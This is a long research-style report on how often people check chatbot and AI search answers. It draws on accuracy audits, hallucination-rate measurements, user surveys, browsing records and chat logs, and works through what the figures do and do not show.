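Repeating a question also changed which pages were retrieved. Over 20 runs, GPT-5.5 retrieved an average of 132 different pages per question. About 45% of these appeared in only one run, and fewer than 8% appeared in 14 or more. Jiang and colleagues also found that ChatGPT was more likely to cite pages when the search service had returned long extracts from them. They don't treat the length as the cause, but a page with plenty of usable text may have an advantage even if it isn't the best authority. ODI, a British institute that studies data, also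 noted high levels of inconsistency in answers about UK public services.

### How often models guess

A chatbot could make checking easier by admitting when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page explains that an AI system wrote the questions from academic and industry sources in six broad fields. The test measures what a model has learned in training, and models lose points for wrong answers but can decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience* also gives its name to the 2025 paper *AA-Omniscience*, which separates a model's accuracy from its "hallucination rate":

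Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions the model did not answer correctly

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reported a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score on the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), but that score also rewards correct answers, so it doesn't by itself measure how often the model guesses. The hallucination rate can change quickly between versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra.

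A hallucination rate of 59% means that a model gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, not 59% of all questions. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. At that rate, it gives about 18 wrong answers and declines the other 12 questions. If it answered 95 correctly, the same rate would produce only about three wrong answers. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in the test for the share of questions it answered correctly. Everyday questions are often easier than those in the test, and a chatbot can search the web for facts its model lacks.

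The rate is more useful as a measure of how much warning users get. Suppose a second model also answers 70 questions correctly but guesses wrongly on only 10% of the rest. It gives three wrong answers and declines to answer 27 questions. Its users have more questions left to look up, but they know which ones, and only about 4% of the answers they receive are wrong. About 20% of the first model's answers are wrong, and its guessing alone gives users no way to tell which ones.

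### Asking a second chatbot

Some people check a chatbot's answer by asking another chatbot. This corrects an error only if the second chatbot answers correctly and the user notices the difference and believes the right answer.

How often that happens can't be worked out from each chatbot's error rate alone, because it also depends on how much their errors overlap. Forum AI found errors in 25% of Gemini's answers and 9% of ChatGPT's. At those rates, if a user checks Gemini's answers with ChatGPT and their errors are unrelated, ChatGPT's answer will be free of errors in 91% of the cases where Gemini's contains one. This falls to 64% if ChatGPT errs only on questions that Gemini also gets wrong. For a user who starts with ChatGPT and checks with Gemini, the corresponding figures are lower, at 75% and 0%.

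Disagreement between the chatbots can also mislead the user. If their errors were unrelated, only ChatGPT would be wrong on about seven of 100 questions, and only Gemini on about 23. A user who started with ChatGPT and switched to Gemini's answer whenever the two disagreed would correct about seven wrong answers but replace about 23 right ones with wrong ones.

Chatbots do share some errors. Copilot and Gemini also named Francis as pope after his death. Forum AI found that when comparing childcare costs, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all made mistakes that exaggerated how unusual the United States is. These individual cases show that chatbots can share errors, but not how often they do.

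The BBC and EBU found serious problems other than sourcing in 47% of chatbot answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. If every chatbot had these rates and people asked the two questions equally often, 28% of answers would have such a problem on average. But when one chatbot's answer had a problem, a second chatbot's answer to the same question would also have one in 41% of cases, because most of the failures would concern the earthquake. This would happen even if the chatbots shared no sources or training, since some questions are hard for all of them. Users most need an independent check on those questions.

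Shared sources can add to the overlap. Grok's search results rely heavily on Reddit and YouTube, as ChatGPT's do, so Claude might be a more independent check on ChatGPT than Grok. Even so, two chatbots can cite the same poor page. When asked about liberals' views on gun regulation, Claude and Grok both cited the blog of an online ammunition shop. Stronger answers to the same question cited polling organisations and court documents. A user who compared only the wording of the two answers could have mistaken the shop for two separate sources.

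## Surveys of how people use chatbots and say they check

Surveys are the simplest way to find out how often people check what a chatbot tells them, since audits can only show how often a check would find something wrong. Surveys reach people who would never share their chat logs, and they can cover a whole country in a week. But they only record what people say they do, and a small change in the wording of a question can double the reported rate.

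### How many people use chatbots to find information

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a February survey of 5,119 adults by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them every day. The most common purpose was searching for information, which about four in ten adults did, or roughly 80% of chatbot users. Six in ten adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Another 10% didn't know whether they had read one, so the true share may be higher.

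Health is one of the main subjects people use chatbots for. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 34% of 3,488 American adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons in June. A quarter of adults used them to diagnose symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Of those who used chatbots for health, 95% found the information at least somewhat helpful. That is weak evidence that the information was accurate, since many people with a minor illness recover whether or not the chatbot identified it correctly.

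For most people, chatbots have not replaced search engines as the place to start. *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior* cites a survey of 2,002 American adults, about a third of whom had used a language model for health questions. Of those who had, 14% went to the model first, while 62% typically started with a search engine. In Britain, Which?'s *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools* reports a survey of 4,189 adults in September 2025. Just over half used AI tools to search, but 24% did so at least a few times a week, compared with 82% for traditional search engines. Among those who used AI to search, 19% said they often or always used it as a substitute for advice from a health professional, rising to 30% among 18 to 34 year olds.

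People use chatbots less for news. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its annual Digital News Report, 10% of people across the countries surveyed used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called chatbots their main source of news. Use was highest among young people and those who already followed the news closely.

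The Reuters Institute also asked these users what they did with chatbots. The most common answer was asking follow-up questions (42%), followed by getting the latest news (35%), getting summaries (34%), judging whether a news source was reliable (33%) and making news easier to understand (30%). When asked why they used chatbots for news, 24% said a chatbot was the first place they went for most things.

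Asking follow-up questions helps people keep editorial control, because they are still deciding what to ask. Asking whether a newspaper is reliable may weaken that control, because it at least partly lets the chatbot decide which sources count. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, about 24% said they used chatbots to fact-check something they had seen online or heard from someone.

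Figures for news use in the United States show how much depends on the question:

- 1% turned to a chatbot first for information about breaking news, in a 2025 Pew poll that Mediaite's *Overhyped?* reported.
- 6% used chatbots for news weekly, in the Reuters Institute's 2026 data, as iMEdD Lab reported.
- 9% got news from chatbots often or sometimes, and another 16% rarely, in August 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*.
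- 13% told Gottfried and colleagues in February 2026 that they used chatbots to get news.

Use may have grown between these surveys, but all four could be accurate even if it hadn't. A person who asks a chatbot about the news once a month would be counted in the 13%, and perhaps in the 9%, but usually not in the 6%.

### What people say about checking

The most detailed survey of how often users check chatbot answers comes from Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*. In May 2025 the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did.

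Warren and colleagues didn't simply ask people whether they checked. They asked how often people "take the following steps to verify the accuracy of a response", and listed seven:

- looking for confirmation online
- reviewing the sources the chatbot gave
- comparing several chatbots
- checking what others had said about the topic online
- discussing it with a friend, colleague or relative
- discussing it with an expert
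- asking the chatbot how confident it was

The first two and the fourth were the most common. Comparing chatbots and asking for a confidence rating were the least common.

The list is so broad that people can easily count as sometimes verifying. Someone who has occasionally talked over an answer with a friend may qualify without ever having opened a source. The standard for always verifying may be very hard to meet. If it required answering "always" to every step, a person who looks up every answer online but never consults an expert might not be one of the 14.

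The 94.7% is also a share of people, not of answers. Suppose all respondents asked the same number of questions. If everyone in this group checked one answer in 100, respondents would check about 2% of all answers, counting the 14 people who always check. If the group checked nine answers in ten, respondents would check about 87%. Both are consistent with the survey.

Other answers suggest that checking is far from routine. Warren and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with several statements, where 3 is neutral and 5 is the strongest agreement. "I often double-check AI responses for accuracy" averaged 3.41. But the averages were close to neutral for assuming answers were accurate unless proven otherwise (3.10) and for fact-checking only information that seemed obviously false (3.12). Someone who checks only what looks false can still truthfully say that they verify some answers.

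Respondents could choose any number of reasons for checking. The most common were to make sure of the facts for themselves (58.5%) and to make sure before passing them on (52.2%). Fewer (38.9%) said they checked because a subject was important or high-stakes. This is some evidence against the idea that people check only answers that could do serious harm, but those who chose the more general reasons may also have had such answers in mind.

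About 81% said they had received at least one false or inaccurate answer in the past 30 days. The other 19% may have received only correct answers or may have missed the errors, and a survey can't show which.

Participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, the interview-style study from 2025, reported checking much more diligently. Of 187 users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, 38% said they always verified ChatGPT's answers, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the participants may have been more used to checking facts than most people. The study also describes people who said they always verified answers but admitted relying uncritically on ChatGPT's summaries, perhaps because they didn't think of a summary as something to verify.

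The questionnaire may have made participants more cautious, because it showed them an example of an answer that a chatbot had invented. One participant wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust." The researchers acknowledge that some responses may reflect the example more than participants' past experience.

Far fewer people reported checking health information. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people from several countries in May 2024, through a website that pays research participants. Of the 63 who had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, 12 said they had cross-checked it and 30 said they had followed the advice. Of the 291 who had used search engines, 144 said they had cross-checked what they found and 184 said they had followed it.

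At least 18 of the 30 people who followed a chatbot's advice (60%) didn't report checking it, because only 12 chatbot users reported cross-checking at all. The same calculation for search engines gives at least 40 of 184, or 22%. The true figures could be higher for both, so this doesn't prove that chatbot users were less careful. But it is hard to reconcile with Yun and Bickmore's view that people used chatbots more cautiously, which they based on fewer people following the advice.

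People most often checked information from search engines by consulting a health professional. Those who described how they had checked a chatbot mentioned Google results, established medical websites, professional publications and a podcast, but no doctor or nurse. This difference may be due to chance, because the survey included so few chatbot users. The figure of 12 out of 63 is also imprecise, and a larger sample of similar people could plausibly have given anything from 11% to 30%.

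### The 4% who click through

The Reuters Institute asked people in 27 countries and territories who used chatbots for news how often they clicked through to the original sources. Of all survey respondents, 4% said they did so always or often, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. Some reports misread this as meaning that only 4% of chatbot users click through. PPC Land, a marketing news site, presented the figure as a result from a survey of chatbot users. The Decoder, which covers AI, correctly gave it as a share of all respondents, but wrote in a heading that almost nobody clicks through.

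The 4% who said they always or often clicked links is a share of all respondents, including those who never use a chatbot for news. In these countries, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news. Dividing 4 by 9 gives 44% of those users, though because both figures are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 53%. GIJN's *‘Unsettled Time’* (2026), an article about the Digital News Report by a network of investigative journalists, gives the share as 42%, or about 38 of the 90 chatbot users in every 1,000 respondents.

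The comparison with search engines has the same flaw. If 45% of all respondents used search engines for news, the 19% who often click would be 42% of users, the same as for chatbots. Differences between countries can also mislead in this way. Only 1% of people in the UK said they often clicked through from chatbots, compared with 8% in South Korea, but more people in South Korea use chatbots for news.

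The 42% may still give too favourable a picture of chatbot users in general, because people who get news from chatbots tend to follow the news closely. Someone asking about a recipe may care less about where the answer came from. The Reuters Institute also warns that people may misremember their clicks or give the answer that sounds best. Measuring how many links people open would require records of their clicks.

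Wanting more detail was the most common reason for clicking across all services, but only 51% of chatbot users who clicked gave it, compared with 59% of search users and 60% of social media users. Chatbot users were more likely to say they wanted to verify the news or find out more about the source. So a click from a chatbot may be less common, but it is more likely to be a check. Some of the lost clicks may come from people who only wanted more detail, which matters to publishers but is less of a loss of editorial control.

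### Chatbots and the 2024 British election

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, surveyed 2,499 British adults in the four days after the July 2024 general election for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They found that 32% of chatbot users had used one to research politics or current affairs before the vote, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters (UK AI Security Institute, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*).

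Yet when the same survey asked where people had got political information over the previous four weeks, only 9% named chatbots. Television came first at 54%, and 29% named internet search. The subject of the question probably helps explain why the chatbot figure is lower than the earlier 13%. Someone who asked ChatGPT about hospital waiting lists may have remembered it when asked about current affairs, but not have thought of it as a source of political information. The longer period should have raised the figure, because Luettgau and colleagues describe the 13% as use in the week before the election.

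Of those who had used chatbots for politics, 89% found them useful and 87% found them accurate. But few voters who needed to ask could have judged accuracy without also looking elsewhere, and the survey did not establish how many did. The users were almost evenly split on whether the chatbot had influenced their perspective, with 47% saying it had. Luettgau and colleagues tested the effect on political knowledge in separate experiments.

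American surveys since then show a similar spread. About 56% of the adults in Verasight's survey said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, and the other 44% did so at least occasionally. But *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reported that only 15% of 1,892 registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots before that year's midterms. People who don't plan to ask a chatbot about an election may still do so when a question occurs to them.

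### Why the figures on checking disagree

Companies' own polls on checking differ from each other as much as from the academic surveys. In a poll by F-Secure (2026), which sells online security products, 35.5% of chatbot users said they rarely or never checked answers. In another poll, described in National Law Review's press release *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*, the figure was about 12%.

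| Survey | Who answered | Most frequent checkers | Least frequent checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | 1,000 monthly users, US | 1.4% always | 3.9% never |
| *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* | 187 users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland | 38% always | 11% never |
| Yun and Bickmore | 63 people who used chatbots for health | 19% had cross-checked in the past year | 81% reported no cross-check |
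| Which? | 2,092 AI search users, UK | 23% often or always compared AI tools | not reported |
| F-Secure | Chatbot users | 29.9% regularly | 35.5% rarely or never |
| National Law Review | AI users, US | 17.4% always | about 12% rarely or never |

Much of this disagreement would remain even if everyone had the same habits. Suppose someone asks a chatbot 40 questions a month and looks up six of the answers on Google, including one about a medicine. This person verifies some of the time by Warren and colleagues' measure and selectively by the German and Swiss study's. Yun and Bickmore would count them as having cross-checked health information. Which? would not count them as checking, because it asked only about comparing one AI tool with another. In F-Secure's poll they might choose "only sometimes" or "rarely", depending on whether they think six in 40 is a lot.

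Frequent users can also seem more or less careful than others, depending on the survey. Which? found that 36% of frequent users often or always compared AI tools, against 11% of less frequent users. In the press release, daily users were slightly less likely than others to say they always verified answers, at 14%. Both could be true of the same people, because someone who asks 20 questions a day has many opportunities to check but would find it very tiring to check every answer.

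The answer options in a survey also affect its results. Warren and colleagues found that 95.4% of users were at least somewhat confident in their ability to judge a chatbot's accuracy. But four of the five possible answers expressed some confidence, and only 44.7% chose "quite" or "extremely" confident. In an earlier poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, half of AI users were not confident that they could tell whether information from chatbots was true. When the Pew Research Center asked people who got news from chatbots how easy it was to tell what was true, it let them say they weren't sure, and 42% did. Another third found it difficult, and 24% found it easy.

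Answers about trust vary in the same way. When Which? asked about AI search tools in general, 47% of users said they trusted the results to a reasonable or great extent. When it asked about each tool by name, 70% to 72% of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot users said they trusted that tool "a fair amount" or "a lot". The two groups overlapped heavily, since ChatGPT users alone made up most of the AI search users surveyed. People may trust the tool they chose more than AI in general, or they may find "a fair amount" easier to agree to than "a reasonable extent".

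Chatbot users are also more likely than non-users to trust chatbots. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of users trusted the news chatbots provided, compared with 17% of non-users, so the overall figure of 20% mostly reflects the views of non-users. Use can be widespread even when trust is low. According to AI Directory (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll found that 51% of Americans used AI for research, but only 21% trusted its information most or almost all of the time.

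Survey respondents also make errors of memory. Few people count the answers they accept, and a check that exposed a mistake is easier to remember than ten answers they read and forgot. When asked how often they check, they may therefore think mainly of the times they did. Asking whether they checked the most recent answer would rely less on memory. It would also produce a figure, such as 150 out of 1,000 people, that estimates how often people check more directly than "sometimes" does.

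People may also want to look careful, particularly when the questions remind them that chatbots make mistakes. But this can't be the whole explanation, because many admit they don't check. In F-Secure's poll, 89.5% said checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility, yet more than a third said they rarely or never did it.

Companies have some freedom to choose which result to emphasise. The press release's title says that only 17% "consistently" check, but it could have highlighted the 88% in the same poll who check at least sometimes. Similarly, a headline about Warren and colleagues' 1,000 users could report that only 4% never check or that 99% don't always check. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites a figure from the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne that 66% of employees rely on AI output without verifying its accuracy. That could describe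 people who never check or people who only sometimes skip a check.

A security company has an interest in finding that people are careless, while a chatbot company might prefer to find that they are careful. Four of the six researchers on the YouGov survey worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot, and the survey produced some of the most reassuring figures. But the researchers published their questions and answer options, so readers can see how little checking counted as "sometimes".

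F-Secure says people's sense of responsibility differs from their behaviour because a reflective mental process governs the first and an automatic one governs the second. Two survey questions can't establish that. People may believe that checking is their job and still deliberately decide that most of their questions are low-stakes, more like one about a sponge cake than one about a child's medicine.

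## Records of what people click and ask

Browsing records and chat transcripts capture each click or message as it happens, so they don't depend on people's memory or on what they mean by "often", as survey answers about checking do. The main studies using these records cover Google's AI Overviews, ChatGPT, Claude and a mixture of chatbots. Their headline rates vary from 1% to 29%, largely because some studies count the links people open and others count what people type in reply.

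### Clicks on pages with an AI Overview

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults for the Pew Research Center in March 2025. They recorded what people did after 91,121 visits to Google results pages. About 18% of searches produced an AI Overview.

| Next action | Pages with an AI Overview | Pages without one |
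|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% | not applicable |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched Google again or went to another site | about 65% | about 69% |

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) relied on searches repeated in April, because the researchers could not see the pages as they had appeared in March. They collected up to three cited sources from each Overview, the number Google showed on a desktop computer before the user expanded the list. A person who expanded it and opened the fourth source would count as having gone to another site, so this rule could undercount clicks on the Overview. Another rule could overcount them, because a click on a page that appeared in both the Overview and the ordinary results counted as a click on the Overview. A session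 ended when the person left the browser for at least five seconds, so someone who switched to a messaging app to ask a friend might be counted in the 26%.

Google showed Overviews for 8% of searches of one or two words and 53% of those with ten or more. People may click less on results for long questions even without an Overview, so Chapekis and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with one factor while others stay the same. They controlled for query length, whether the query began with a question word, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and each person's general tendency to click or to end a session.

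With these controls, searches with an Overview still had about half the odds of a click and 1.6 times the odds of ending the session. Those figures apply to the simplest queries, because the difference in the models varies with the query's wording. For a ten-word question with a noun and a verb, which is closer to what someone might ask a chatbot, the coefficients imply that the odds of a click were only about a fifth lower, though that estimate is imprecise.

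The study can't show that Overviews caused the difference, because Google chooses which searches get one. Google may choose questions with short, settled answers, and people would click on fewer results for those even without an Overview. The study controls for a query's wording but not for its subject or what the person needed. "How many ounces are in a pound" and "how should I treat a bad burn" therefore have almost the same values on the control variables, although the second gives people much more reason to keep reading.

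Experimental evidence suggests that Overviews cause much of the difference. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a randomised field experiment in which Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches without any click by 33%. A 38% reduction would lower Pew's 15% to about 9%, close to the 8% in the browsing data. Participants who saw Overviews were no more satisfied, which is some evidence against the idea that Overviews only spared them unwanted clicks.

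A drop in clicks on ordinary results matters for editorial control, because a person who opens a result has chosen a source. Some people may also click to check the Overview's answer. For example, a person might read Google's Overview about burns and then open a hospital's page further down to check the answer against a source the Overview may not have used. The log would look the same if they had opened that page without reading the Overview.

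### From ChatGPT to other websites

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) measured how often people left ChatGPT for another website. It used records of American desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025, collected by Comscore, a company that measures web traffic. During those months OpenAI introduced web search in ChatGPT, first for subscribers and finally, in February 2025, for people without an account.

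The records contain web addresses and times, but no prompts or answers. Shi and colleagues therefore grouped page loads of the same conversation into a session and started a new session after a gap of more than an hour. They counted a referral when the browser reported that a visit to an outside site had come from ChatGPT.

A referral occurred in 5.4% of 409,133 ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of 61.7 million Google queries. Comparing whole sessions with single queries if anything favours ChatGPT, because a session can offer several chances to click. The gap was still about 29 percentage points after Shi and colleagues adjusted for differences between households and between weeks, so it doesn't arise simply because ChatGPT attracts people who rarely click.

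About 74% of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded referral from it in ten months, compared with 10% for Google. This does not necessarily mean that a large group of people never open a source, because the average household had only about seven recorded sessions. If every session had the same 5.4% chance of a referral, about two thirds of households with seven sessions would have none.

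Single messages led to a referral even less often. In July 2025, the only month in which Comscore recorded messages well, 1.3% of 184,030 messages from logged-in users led to a referral. Many of these messages can't have had a source to open, since people also use ChatGPT to rewrite emails or work through homework. The monthly share of sessions that led to a referral rose from 2.6% to a peak of 6.7% as web search spread, and it may have changed since. Shi and colleagues cite a November 2026 OpenAI report that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's.

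People who follow a link from ChatGPT to another site are not always checking a claim. Compared with Google, ChatGPT sent a larger share of its referrals to reference works, academic publishers, sites for programmers and online tools. Some of these visitors may be checking a claim, for example in a journal article, but those who open an image editor are probably working on a task. In a subset of 5,318 referrals, 24% led to a site's homepage, which would seldom confirm a particular claim.

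Sessions were most likely to include a referral when people were also browsing sites for programmers (13.6%) or academic research (12.9%). The rate was one of the lowest when they were browsing reference sites. These people may have been checking facts on sites they already had open, or been satisfied with the chatbot's answer.

### What happens to ordinary searches

People who replace Google with ChatGPT give up the results page, where they would have chosen among sources. To see how often this happens, Shi and colleagues tracked the use of Google, Bing and Yahoo in 45,386 households that were active every month. They could follow 1,008 of these households as they began to use ChatGPT regularly, which meant at least three weeks in a row.

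In their first four weeks, the new users made about nine more searches a week than households that started later. After five months they made about 14 fewer, a fall of 39% from their earlier level. Some of the extra searches at the start may have been to check ChatGPT's answers. But people may also have started a new job or course that led them to use both ChatGPT and search, and such a change could affect the later fall too.

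On 5 February 2025, 945 households that had been using ChatGPT without an account gained access to its web search. This offers a better test because OpenAI chose the date. Shi and colleagues compared these households with 429 that used Google's Gemini. They detected no overall change in ordinary searches, but the true change could have been an increase or decrease of nearly four searches a week.

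Households that had searched least made 3.7 fewer searches a week, a fall of 36%, while the others showed no fall. These light searchers added only about one recorded ChatGPT session for every 34 searches they gave up. One session can answer several questions, and the records probably miss many conversations held without an account, but ChatGPT still may not account for the whole fall. If light searchers did move their questions to ChatGPT, they lost the list of results and, judging by the referral rate, seldom opened ChatGPT's sources instead.

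### How people reply to an answer

Clicks leave out people who question the chatbot itself. Biswas and Lin studied these replies in 489,283 pairs, each made up of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from two collections. ShareChat contains conversations that people made public, and the study used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to share them for research. A language model sorted the replies by these rules:

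| Label | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Asks for evidence, reasons or confirmation without offering another answer | "What is your source?" |
| Challenging | Disputes the answer, points out an error or proposes a correction | "The notice says Monday" |
| Accepting | Carries on from the answer without visible doubt | Asks for the next step |
| Not qualifying | Doesn't respond to a claim that anyone could check | A bare "ok" |

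The model labelled a message as challenging if it both asked for a source and offered a correction. About three quarters of the replies qualified, and 28.7% of those were checks or challenges, which Biswas and Lin group as scrutiny. The scrutiny rate was 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat.

The 28.7% is a share of only the replies most likely to show scrutiny. As a share of all replies, the figure is 22%. The study also leaves out any answer that ended a conversation, because there was no next message to label. If each of the 98,007 conversations ended with one such answer, users visibly scrutinised about 18% of all answers. The omitted answers matter because someone who gets a dose from a chatbot and then measures it out may never write back.

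Correcting labelling errors could raise the rate again. One human reviewer agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels, but only 81% of the accepting labels. If all the replies wrongly labelled as accepting were really checks or challenges, the rate among qualifying replies would be about 40%.

Scrutiny was heavily concentrated in some conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying replies, users checked or challenged at least 71% of those replies. After challenging one answer, users challenged the next 35% of the time, compared with 10% after accepting one. One objection might lead to another, or some conversations might contain many objections throughout. To separate these explanations, Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of replies within each conversation. About three quarters of the gap remained, so most of it came from differences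 between conversations.

The type of request probably explains some of those differences. Scrutiny was very high in 14% of conversations that began with a request for technical help, 12% of those that began with a search for information, and 5% of those about writing. A user whose program crashes learns of the mistake without looking for it. Telling the chatbot about it counts as a challenge, but it is weak evidence that the same user would question a wrong date or dose.

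Biswas and Lin also looked for phrases that appeal to an authority, such as "research suggests". These appeared in 31.9% of the answers, while only 1.33% contained a web address the user could open, a ratio of 24 to 1. A reviewer checked about 20 of the answers containing these phrases and found that roughly a third did not appeal to an authority, which would reduce the ratio to about 16 to 1.

Missing data makes the ratio harder to interpret. The ShareChat files had no separate record of sources for ChatGPT or Gemini. In Perplexity's files, 40% of the answers that seemed to cite a source had none attached. Users may have seen links that are missing from the files, so the ratio describes the saved text better than what people could have opened.

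Appeals to authority did not seem to discourage questions. After adjusting for subject, model and answer length, Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of checks to acceptances was 18% higher, and the ratio of challenges to acceptances 7% higher, after answers that contained such an appeal. These small differences don't show that the wording caused the questions, since chatbots may cite research more often on disputed subjects.

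### When Claude produces a document or program

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. It excluded greetings and very short chats. Anthropic used one of its own models to check each conversation for 11 behaviours that the company regards as signs of skilled use. About 12% of the conversations produced an "artifact", such as a document, a program or an interactive tool.

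| Behaviour | All conversations | With an artifact | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds on and refines earlier answers | 85.7% | 94.1% | 84.5% |
| Clarifies the goal before asking for help | 51.1% | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Notices that Claude may lack context | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questions Claude's reasoning | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Checks important facts | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |

People who asked for a document or program gave more instructions, which gave them more control over the request, but they checked facts 40% less often. With 1,209 such conversations, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

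When Claude produced an artifact, users questioned its reasoning less often, even though they refined the work more often. This is unexpected because, across the whole sample, users questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of the conversations in which they refined the work, and in 3.2% of the others.

Anthropic suggests that a polished result may look finished, but it also gives less worrying explanations. Some of these tasks, such as designing a web page, involve few facts. People may also test the result outside the conversation. Running a program is usually a better check than asking Claude whether it works, and the transcript wouldn't include that test. These explanations apply less well to a report full of factual claims, but the figures count documents and programs together.

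The 8.7% is lower than Biswas and Lin's 28.7% largely because the definitions differ. Biswas and Lin count any objection, while Anthropic counts fact-checking, missing context and doubts about reasoning separately. Between 20% and 45% of the Claude conversations contained at least one of the three, depending on how much they overlap. The Claude figures also cover whole conversations, which give a user more chances to check than a single reply does.

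### What "often" would look like in a log

Survey answers about people's habits can be compared with logs of individual occasions only by assuming how many clicks "often" stands for. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* found that 33% of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked the links, and 37% said they sometimes did. Among people who used chatbots for news, 42% said they always or often clicked through, according to GIJN.

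The table shows the expected number of clicks per 100 AI answers, calculated from these responses. The calculation assumes that everyone sees the same number of AI answers and that people who chose other options never click. For news chatbots, it counts everyone outside the 42% as never clicking.

| Assumed meaning | AI answers in search | Chatbots for news |
|---|---|---|
| "Always or often" is 50% of answers, "sometimes" is 15% | 22 | 21 |
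| "Always or often" is 20% of answers, "sometimes" is 5% | 8 | 8 |

Pew's log shows about one click on a cited source per 100 visits to a page with an Overview. That is an eighth of the lower estimate. To get down to one click, the people who say they always or often click would have to do so on only 3% of Overviews, and everyone else would have to click on none. Faulty memory or a wish to look careful probably explains part of this gap, but three differences in measurement could explain a good deal of it:

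- **Unread Overviews.** The log includes Overviews that people scrolled past. If people read only half of them, they clicked on 2% of those they read.
- **Other links on the page.** Some respondents may have been thinking of the ordinary results below the Overview. Adding those clicks raises the recorded rate to 9%, slightly above the lower estimate.
- **Heavy searchers.** A survey counts each person once, but a log counts a frequent searcher many times. Suppose a third of people see ten Overviews a month and click on two, while the rest see 60 and click on none. The average person then clicks on nearly 7% of Overviews, but the log shows 1.5%.

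No study has measured how much each of these contributes. Even so, Pew's figures are good evidence that people rarely open the sources cited in a summary they didn't ask for. Every Overview in the study cited sources, and even if people had read only a quarter of the Overviews, the click rate for those they read would still be low.

The case that survey respondents overstated how often they click is much weaker for ChatGPT. Only 1.3% of ChatGPT messages had a referral, far below the 8% to 21% in the table, but the survey asked about news, and questions about news usually need a web search. Amani and colleagues found that chatbots searched in only about 6% of exchanges. If that was also true of the Comscore households, and every referral came from an answer that used a search, people followed a link after about 22% of those answers. If ChatGPT instead searched for 20% of messages, the figure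 would be 6.5%.

Answers without links could therefore explain the whole gap. The two groups also differ, since people who use chatbots for news tend to follow the news closely, while Comscore's households used ChatGPT for anything. The Comscore records show that few messages lead people to a website, but they don't establish that people exaggerate how often they open a source when they have one.

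Click counts also overstate how often people check a chatbot's answers. The Decoder reported that 44% of chatbot users who clicked through did so to verify facts, and 43% to check the source. Respondents could be counted in both groups, and some of the other clicks would have been for further reading.

Even at Comscore's low rate, a person who sent ChatGPT 200 messages a month would open two or three websites from it. That is compatible with Warren and colleagues' finding that about 95% of users verify answers at least some of the time.

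### Checks that leave no record

Each kind of record can reveal only certain checks:

| Check | In browsing records | In chat transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a cited page | Usually visible | Not visible |
| Searching elsewhere | Visible, but not its purpose | Only if the user mentions it |
| Asking the chatbot for evidence | Not visible | Visible |
| Asking another chatbot | Visible, but not its purpose | Only if the user mentions it |
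| Asking a person or reading a leaflet | Not visible | Only if the user mentions it |
| Comparing the answer with what one knows | Not visible | Only if the user objects |

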